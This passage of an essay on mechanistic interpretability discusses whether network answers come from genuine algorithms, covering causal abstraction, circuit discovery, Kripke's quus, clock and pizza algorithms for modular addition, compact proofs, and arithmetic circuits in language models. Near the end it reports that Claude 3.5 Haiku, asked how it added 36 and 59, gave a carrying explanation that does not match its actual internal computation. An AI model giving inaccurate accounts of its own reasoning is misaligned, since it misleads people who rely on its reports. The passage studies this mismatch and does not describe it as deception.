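Sutter and colleagues found some indirect support for linear maps. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to master the task with two names only after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's. A complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear maps were detecting something about the model, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

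We might instead ask how complex a map must be to fit. As the Pythia model learned the task, simpler nonlinear maps began to fit it perfectly too. A network might then count as running an algorithm to the extent that a simple map fits. But nobody knows how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who use probes to read quantities from activations had the same problem. They proposed controlling for what a probe could memorise, or measuring the length of the description it needs, but never agreed on a solution.

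### Predicting answers to new questions

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to find from a limited set of examples, and one that fits those examples may fail on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it depends on complete information about the network and its possible states. They also tested the maps for the task with two names on names that were not used to find them, and the accuracy was low.

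This check is useful, but it matters how unfamiliar the new questions are. The maps for random Pythia models succeeded on new examples with familiar names. If Sutter and colleagues had tested only these examples, the maps would have seemed to generalise well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since an experimenter can use even a very complicated map to control the network's output. But they deny that every such implementation gives a good explanation. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and a good explanation should help us predict the rest. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs are alike when they consist of shapes and faces. If she does this by judging whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the results, she should also manage a pair of arrows, provided that she can tell up from down.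 If she can tell up from down but fails with the arrows, her internal state probably represents sameness only within a limited range of objects.

They report that Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea using only linear maps to locate variables in language models. Locating these variables helped predict how a model would behave on new versions of a task, including versions that could defeat other prediction methods. For example, when the task was to judge whether a price lay between two bounds, a question might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models answered correctly when they had matched the new question to an algorithm they already used. This is better evidence than a high score on familiar questions, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary map to predict which new questions a model gets right.

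A requirement of this kind would also deal with the network that always answers "not prime". If we explain its answers from 90 to 96 by saying it divides by small primes, we should expect it to answer "prime" for 97, and it doesn't. But Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that what makes an explanation good depends partly on its users' goals and interests. If the algorithm condition included this standard, whether a network's answer was knowledge could depend on which other answers somebody wanted to predict. It seems strange for knowledge to depend on this, though the range of relevant questions already raised a similar problem for people.

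### Different circuits for the same task

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit. A network that decides whether exactly one of two statements is true could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues) examined toy networks exhaustively and found that several algorithms could fit the same network and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. More than one circuit could also meet the usual standards for explaining the same behaviour.

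However, different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C again and has to continue with D. They divided words and word fragments into four groups by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed group for comparison. For each group in each model, they ran a program three times that found a circuit by removing connections with little effect on the output. This gave 75 circuits.

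The circuits differed from group to group, and those for rare words tended to be larger. These differences came largely from which of several interchangeable connections the search program selected, rather than from the models handling common and rare words differently. Even repeated searches within one group found different circuits. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups, and interchange interventions between groups worked too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

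To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy a word after one signal and recall a memorised word after another. The tests distinguished the circuits for these two rules, but the main result still doesn't rule out very small differences between word groups, or differences within the components that the connections join.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means matching the whole model and 0 means doing no better than with the circuit removed:

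| Circuit found using | Score on addition | Score on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found from the mixture does well on both tasks because it mostly combines connections from the two separate circuits, not because the tasks share a method. Only 2 per cent of its connections were in neither of those circuits.

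Rai and colleagues then compared different versions of the same task. Each version's circuit worked on the other version's questions in only 43 of 136 pairs, while just one circuit did in 86 pairs and neither did in 7. Addition had only five pairs, all in one model. Both circuits carried over in three of these and one did in the other two, which is weak evidence that this model has several quite separate ways of adding.

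A circuit can thus reproduce a network's answers without revealing whether they all come from one algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation of this second kind. But we need a map between an algorithm's steps and the network's activations to compare them. If any map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that the comparison won't single out one explanation.

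### Plus and quus

All these experiments use a finite number of questions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt about what such evidence can establish. He defined an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and we ask her for 68 + 57. We expect her to say 125. But her previous answers fit addition and quus equally well. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so if she had meant quus by "plus" all along, she ought to say 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. The sceptic can then ask how she knows that "counting" didn't have an equally odd meaning for heaps of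 57 or more.

Suppose we test a network on all 3,136 sums of two numbers from 1 to 56, and it gets them all right. If we pair each sum as a base with each sum as a source, we can perform nearly 10 million interchange interventions on a single variable. But these interventions can't show whether the network computes addition or quus. We can write quus as an algorithm with one variable for the ordinary sum and another for whether both numbers are below 57. The second variable has the value "yes" for every base and every source, so swapping it never changes anything.

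Interventions still provide evidence beyond the network's answers. They can show that the network uses the same activations in the same way for all 3,136 sums, which would be surprising if it had memorised each one separately. It would then be reasonable to expect the same method to work for larger numbers. But a network that computed quus could contain a part that stays inactive until a number reaches 57, and swapping activations between sums of smaller numbers would never activate it. Rai and colleagues found that models sometimes do treat different versions of a task differently.

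We can settle this question by asking the network for 68 + 57. If the domain is finite, we can in principle test every sum in it. There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, few enough for a computer to run them all. This would rule out every quus-like function that gives a different answer within the domain, but it would not rule out different algorithms that give the same answers. Interventions are most useful for distinguishing between those algorithms.

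### When a wrong answer is a mistake

One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that what a person means by "plus" depends on the answers she would give to all possible sums. Kripke objected that people are inclined to make mistakes. If "plus" meant whatever function matched all her answers, including the careless ones, none of them could be wrong by her own standard.

The network that gives 16 for 7 + 8 raises the same difficulty. Ordinary addition matches 99 of its answers on the 100 sums of two numbers from 1 to 10, so we could accept an approximate match and say that the network adds but makes one mistake. But a network that computes quus agrees with addition on only 3,136 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, or about 31 per cent, and nobody would say that it adds but makes 6,864 mistakes. The description stops being reasonable somewhere between 99 and 31 per cent, and the definition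 of causal abstraction includes no threshold.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's suggestion that we prefer simpler algorithms is sensible for making predictions. They note that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so training may be more likely to produce ordinary addition than addition with one arbitrary exception. Kripke thought that simplicity could help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already understood what fact they were about. For a network, part of that fact is clear, since either some mechanism treats 7 + 8 specially or none does. But if none does, and the error comes from the way ordinary parts of the network interact, even a complete description of the weights might leave us unsure whether to call it a slip.

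Their other suggestion was that the network might belong to a larger system that tends to correct the answer 16. This gives us a reason to call 16 a mistake, whichever algorithm we find simplest. The suggestion wouldn't help with an isolated network whose errors nothing corrects, and a larger system could also "correct" right answers into wrong ones.

An interchange intervention accuracy below 1 has several possible causes. When the algorithm that checks both price bounds failed to predict Alpaca's output, Alpaca might have made a mistake, the map might have been slightly wrong, or Alpaca might have used another method. GPT-2 small added its three numbers without error, so mistakes on ordinary sums cannot explain why x + y only partly fitted its middle layers.

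This matters for the algorithm condition even when the answer is right. Suppose the network that gives 16 for 7 + 8 also gives the correct answer, 7, for 3 + 4. If it runs ordinary addition and occasionally slips, the 7 came from a correct algorithm. If it runs addition with a special rule, its algorithm is correct only for a domain that leaves out 7 + 8. The steps that led to 7 may be the same under both descriptions. Even if we judged only those steps, we would still have to say what makes them steps in addition rather than in quus.

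## Modular addition in small networks

Some of these difficulties disappear for a network trained on modular addition. There are only 12,769 sums of two numbers modulo 113, so a computer can check them all and would find any quus-like exception. Researchers have also described a provably correct algorithm for such networks and recorded how a network comes to use it during training. If the algorithm condition can pick out answers that are right by more than luck, it should be able to do so here.

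*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer with a single layer. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. It computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score. The numbers are given as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network replaces each symbol with an embedding, a list of 128 values that training adjusts. An attention mechanism then combines information about the two numbers at the equals sign, and 512 simple units process the result. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the other 8,900 or so, nearly all of which it eventually got right.

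### The Fourier algorithm

We can picture the numbers from 0 to p − 1 as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. To add b to a, we start at a's point and turn through b's angle. Every full turn brings us back to where we were, so we get the remainder without having to divide. The algorithm can also space the numbers differently. At frequency k, each number is k places further round the circle than the one before, so the angle for a is 2πka/p. (A full turn is 2π.)

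If we write w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Replace a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
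4. Do the same at several frequencies, add up each candidate's scores and return the candidate with the highest total.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the third step as winding the clock back from a + b by every possible c. If c is the right answer, we end up at 0, where the cosine is highest.

For example, take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1. Each number is 72 degrees further round than the last, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. The algorithm gets the same result from sines and cosines alone. The first formula in step 2 gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and the second gives 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. The scores are then:

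| Candidate c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

We can prove that the algorithm always gives the right answer if p is prime and k is not a multiple of p. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. So c scores 1 only if k(a + b − c)/p is a whole number, which means p divides k(a + b − c). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Since p doesn't divide k, it divides a + b − c, so c and a + b leave the same remainder after division by p. Exactly one number from 0 to p − 1 meets this condition, and it is the right answer. The right answer also has the highest total if we add the scores from several such frequencies, because at each frequency it scores 1 and every other candidate scores less.

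The proof requires p to be prime because otherwise some frequencies produce ties. On a 12-hour clock face with k = 2, for instance, the numbers 3 and 9 are at the same point, so the algorithm can't distinguish them.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

In theory a single frequency is enough, but at p = 113 a small inaccuracy in the activations could give a wrong answer the highest score. The right answer scores 1, and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. This margin of about 0.0015 is the same at every frequency, because changing the frequency k only changes which numbers are neighbours on the circle.

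At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer, since 14 × 8 is one less than 113. But at frequency 35 those two score −0.99. Adding the scores from both frequencies raises the margin to about 0.045. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other number scores more than about 2.6, so the margin is about 2.4.

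*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4 when the modulus is 113, and twelve have at least an even chance of giving one above 1.2 when it is a million. Networks in the paper's experiments rarely relied on a single frequency.

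### Evidence from inside the network

The proof doesn't cover any particular network, so it takes experiments to find out whether one uses the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves. Any pattern across the 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies. The embeddings contained substantial waves at only six of these frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of the five. The algorithm's five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

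These patterns would be surprising if the network were doing something else, but they don't show that the network depends on them. So Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers higher probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on sums |
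|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Let the units affect the scores only through the five frequencies' sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Stop the units from affecting the scores through those sines and cosines | 5.27 |

Removing the five frequencies made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 units with values from the matching formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. They also trained four more networks from different random weights. Each used its own three or four frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53, and the same tests gave similar results.

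This is strong evidence that the network calculates with waves at these frequencies, but weaker evidence of how it combines the waves for a with those for b. Nanda and colleagues mostly removed or replaced parts of the calculation instead of using interchange interventions.

### From memorised answers to a general method

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network got its training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, when it rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It looks as if the network suddenly learned to add.

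Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track what was happening in the meantime. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies that the finished network would use, so it measures how well the general algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, so it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorised answers.

During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was learning its training pairs without the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although performance on training and test pairs barely changed. The network was building the general algorithm while it still had the memorised answers. Its performance on test pairs improved only in the last stage, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes,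 when it lost most of what it had memorised. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain that noise from the memorised answers interferes with the general algorithm until this last stage.

Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, probably caused the change. The general algorithm gets the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched to the general algorithm.

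Suppose 50 + 80 is one of the training pairs. After 1,400 passes the network correctly answers 17 because it has memorised this sum, and after 14,000 passes it gets the same answer by calculating it. The same fact makes the answer right in both cases, so neither the causal condition nor sensitivity distinguishes them. The algorithm condition can, but only if we choose the right domain. A table of memorised answers is also a procedure that provably returns the right value for every sum in the table, so the memorising network meets the condition if the domain is the 3,800 training pairs, but not if the domain has to include the other pairs. Perhaps it should meet the condition, since we usually say that a child who has memorised the times tables knows that 7 × 8 = 56. But then the condition may add little beyond requiring a correct answer.

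For a long stretch of training, memorisation and calculation also both contribute to the network's answers. After 5,000 passes, the network may answer 17 partly because it has memorised the sum and partly because the five frequencies favour 17. The algorithm condition doesn't specify how much the correct algorithm must contribute to the answer.

### The pizza algorithm

Small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of them, attention gave every position the same fixed weight, which makes it harder for the network to multiply the sines and cosines for a by those for b, as step 2 of the Fourier algorithm requires.

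These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to average the points for a and b instead of adding the angles. The average lies midway between the two points, inside the circle. For any given answer, the midpoints of all the pairs with that answer lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore identify the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza, so Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm and called the earlier one the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm gives each candidate the score

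|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the clock algorithm's score. The first part appears because the midpoint is closer to the centre when a and b are further apart. To get this score, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which it can do approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and simple units can easily compute absolute values.

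The algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the first part of the score is never 0. The earlier proof then still works, because multiplying all the candidates' scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which is highest. But for nearly opposite numbers at p = 59, that factor is only about 0.027, which reduces the margin at a single frequency from about 0.006 to 0.00015. The proof also assumes exact cosines, but the network has only approximate ones.

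Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in one of the networks with fixed attention and found that the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula explained only 75 per cent. With a single circle, the network got 33 per cent of sums right and failed on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, as the pizza algorithm would. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right. Different circles have different pairs of opposite numbers, so each can make up for some of the others' failures, and the whole network adds reliably even though no single part of it does.

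Zhong and colleagues then gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary. The networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly definite point, which came later in wider networks. Some may have used both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Many networks used neither. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones did. The others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not establish how these networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how often it appears probably depends a good deal on how researchers design and train the networks.

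### One algorithm or two

Researchers also dispute whether the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. They looked at all the units with the same frequency together, at the point where information enters the units. In the clock network, the pairs of numbers filled a disc, just as in the pizza network. If the clock network had already added the angles, every pair would have been on the edge of a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

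This doesn't refute everything Nanda and colleagues found. They found the sine and cosine of the total angle in what the units pass on to the scores, not in what enters the units. A network could first average the two points and then compute the total angle in its units. The Fourier algorithm would then describe the final scores correctly but misdescribe how the network carries out step 2.

McCracken and colleagues try to cover all these networks with a more abstract description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first requirement and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both. A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency does something similar. Frequency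 14 favours the right answer and the numbers 8 and 16 away from it. Other frequencies favour other groups, and the right answer is the only number they all favour strongly.

In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues replaced the activations with simple sums of waves and often kept 100 per cent accuracy, even with four layers. Deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it, which brought them closer to the actual theorem.

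This approximate Chinese remainder theorem is a template that leaves out how a network calculates the waves. The clock and the pizza are both ways of filling it in. But a less detailed description is easier to satisfy, as with the uninformative algorithm that fitted every layer of GPT-2 small. The template is more informative than that algorithm, but agreement on it doesn't show which steps led to a particular answer.

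The choice of description can also hide an algorithm. When researchers analysed networks trained on modular multiplication, they found waves at every frequency and no obvious method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they were using the wrong coordinates. Writing numbers as powers turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2, as does 3 × 4 = 12. Ordering the numbers by exponent revealed only a few frequencies in a network trained to multiply modulo 113. The network multiplied by adding the exponents on a circle.

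### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose members we can combine according to certain rules. The rearrangements of a list form another group. Doing one rearrangement and then another gives a third, which researchers have trained networks to predict.

Chughtai and Nanda's group extended the Fourier algorithm to these networks. Just as a rotation can represent a number in modular addition, a matrix (a table of numbers that transforms points in space) can represent a rearrangement. Multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. According to the group, the network roughly carries out this multiplication.

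McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks under identical conditions and reached a different conclusion, that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. With a pack of cards, for example, one coset might contain all the shuffles that move the bottom card to the top. Knowing which coset the result belongs to narrows the possibilities, and enough cosets together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that all such networks multiply matrices. They think it fits their own template, since the groups of numbers that each frequency favours are approximate cosets.

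Both methods are correct ways to combine rearrangements, so the algorithm condition might not require us to decide between them. But we should worry that careful researchers found different algorithms in very similar networks. If the evidence can lead us to attribute one correct algorithm to a network that runs another, it might also lead us to attribute a correct algorithm to a network that runs a faulty one.

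In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether a description of the network was good enough to prove that the network is accurate. They couldn't derive a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. A fuller description that partly united the two gave them a strong guarantee for many of their networks, but not all.

### Compact proofs

The test comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and prove that this number is always a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The most obvious such program runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. A description of how the network works can make the program much faster by showing which parts of the calculation matter and which inputs can be handled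 together. The program uses the worst case for whatever the description leaves out.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks work in a fairly simple way. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copy the numbers they attend to, so the largest usually dominates. The average results were:

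| How the program works | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Uses the network's division into three parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Uses more of the description of each part | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are 99.9 per cent accurate in every row, but the rows differ in how much of that accuracy Gross and colleagues could prove from their understanding of the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Gross and colleagues found signs that descriptions closer to what the network does allow a better trade-off.

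We can check how accurately a network adds modulo 113 by running all 12,769 sums, so we don't need a compact proof for that. But running the sums doesn't show how the network adds. The proof about cosines establishes that the Fourier algorithm is correct, whether or not any network uses it. A compact proof connects how the network works to how accurate it is, by showing that the parts we have described are enough for a certain level of accuracy, whatever the rest of the network does.

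Even so, the proof doesn't strictly show that the network follows the algorithm, because the guarantee is valid for any weights, including those of a network that works in a different way. But a bad description of the network usually gives a low guarantee. A short proof with a high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for the description that made it possible, much as a successful prediction is evidence for a theory. Researchers could still find another description that supports an equally good proof.

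Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to modular addition in networks that use the pizza algorithm. The difficult part is the layer of simple units, each of which they treat as a thin rectangle under a curve. The units' combined output then approximates the area under the curve, which a known formula gives exactly. This explains why many crude units can produce an accurate wave.

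The main obstacle to compact proofs is the part of a network that has no recognisable structure. Its effects may be tiny in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction, and these allowances add up across components. Some of Gross and colleagues' programs could guarantee an accuracy of only about 3 in a million for networks that were almost always right. The problem is likely to be much worse in large language models, even where they represent numbers by angles, as Feucht and colleagues found Llama doing.

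## Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add while learning to continue text. Ordinary addition, unlike addition with a fixed modulus, has no largest sum, so we can't check all of a model's answers. We therefore depend more on finding out how the model gets them.

The addition method most children learn at school works for whole numbers of any length. To add 36 and 59, we add the last digits to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. We then add the tens and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 95. A language model that has to answer at once can work through only a limited number of columns in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers. Any algorithm it runs may therefore be correct only for numbers up to a certain size.

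How a model reads and writes numbers also matters. Llama 3 models treat each number up to 999 as a single symbol, so they must produce all of "578" in one step, and the symbol for 347 doesn't show that the number ends in 7. Gemma 2 models read and write one digit at a time, so they can write the first digit of an answer and leave the rest for later.

### Partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models learn a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorise the answers, and concluded that they do neither. They studied two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The questions were bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =" and covered the four basic operations. For the smaller Llama model, the numbers and answers ranged from 0 to 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues used only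 questions the model answered correctly.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit by patching activations from one question, such as "21 + 17 =", into another and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention components copied information about the numbers and the operation to the equals sign, where blocks of units in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, judged by the score it gave the right answer. About 200 units per layer in those blocks, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough.

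Many of these units followed recognisable heuristics. One responded strongly to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the answer left a certain remainder after division, or when one of the numbers in the question fell within a certain range. A program matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the questions that activated a unit most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the heuristic covered, which is a fairly loose standard.

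No single heuristic of this kind identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, since the unit for 150 to 180 favours 31 different numbers. But the model adds up the contributions from many units. If a second unit favours numbers from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three favour. The frequencies in a network for modular addition single out an answer in much the same way.

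Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute separately and in no particular order. A bag of heuristics could still give the right answer to every sum in some range if it contained enough rules of the right strengths. We would need a proof covering the whole range, like the compact proofs for small networks, to show that it did. Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit on a sample of 100 questions for each operation.

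### A rough total and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path in the model produces a rough total and another works out the last digit. The second path works partly like a table of memorised results. It contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Combining this with the rough total gives 95.

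Haiku doesn't seem to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as the school method does, but its method could still be a correct algorithm. Suppose a model always gets the last digit right, and then picks the number ending in that digit that is closest to its rough total. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the model will be right whenever its rough total is less than 5 away from the true one. If the true total is 95, a rough total of 92 would lead it to return 95, but a rough total of 89 would lead it to return 85.

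A procedure of this kind gives correct answers for any range of sums over which the estimate stays within 5 of the true sum. A rough estimate can be that accurate for two-digit numbers, but for a sum in the millions the estimate would have to be nearly exact.

The evidence for the two paths comes from an indirect method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a second network to imitate the blocks of units in the original. The parts of this second network, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original units, which tend to respond to many unrelated things. The imitation of Haiku had 30 million features. For each question, the researchers draw a graph of how the features affect one another, then check it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

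Lindsey and colleagues report that these graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Their analysis of 36 + 59 therefore doesn't show how much of Haiku's addition works this way.

### The model's description of its method

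Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This doesn't match the two paths the researchers had found.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model can learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has no such examples of how to do sums internally, so it develops its own methods. If so, Haiku's description is plausible text about addition, and we have no reason to expect it to match the calculation.

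The mismatch means that we can't find out which algorithm a model runs by asking it, though it doesn't mean that Haiku adds badly or is trying to deceive anyone. An explanation given after the answer can't have helped produce it, but if Haiku had written out the columns first, it could have used them.

Goldman requires believers to get the important causal links right, but his examples concern links in the world outside the believer. Haiku is wrong about its own steps, so the requirement doesn't clearly count against it. Extending the requirement to steps inside the believer would be harsh, since most people couldn't describe how their brains produce the answer to 3 + 4.

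### Columns and carries

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a method closer to the one taught in school. ("Modular" here means that the model handles the digits in separate parts, not that it uses remainders.) They studied two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, another open model, and looked for units whose activations depended on the digits in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column. A unit with similar activations for all three may help to produce the final 8.

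They then used interchange interventions to test the groups of units they had found. The base might be 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 261 + 512 = 773. If one group of units produces only the last digit, copying its activations from the source into the base should change 578 to 573. The table gives the share of 200 additions in which such a swap changed only the intended digit.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
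|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures are high for a precise change to one digit of a three-digit answer, but they leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit lowered the average probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Only 31 of those points went to the intended answer, and about 30 went to answers that don't combine digits from the base and source. The circuits are also large. On average, about 60 per cent of the units in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

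No column in these sums adds up to 10 or more. Of all pairs of three-digit numbers with a three-digit total, only about 34 per cent meet this condition. Adding each column separately gives the right answer for all of those pairs and none of the others, so the model needs some way of dealing with carries.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units circuit contains the carry. They took 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 347 + 415 = 762 as the source, where 7 + 5 makes 12. After the swap, the answer should become 582 if the circuit passed on the carry along with the 2, or 572 if it supplied only the last digit. Across 200 such pairs, the swap mainly favoured answers like 572. Something else in the model presumably handles carries, but the experiments don't identify it.

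Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, gave different results. While it computed the first digit of an answer, the circuit for the hundreds column took up between 70 and 90 per cent of the units in a layer. The circuit for the tens column was smaller, and there was none for the ones column. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit detects whether the tens will produce a carry.

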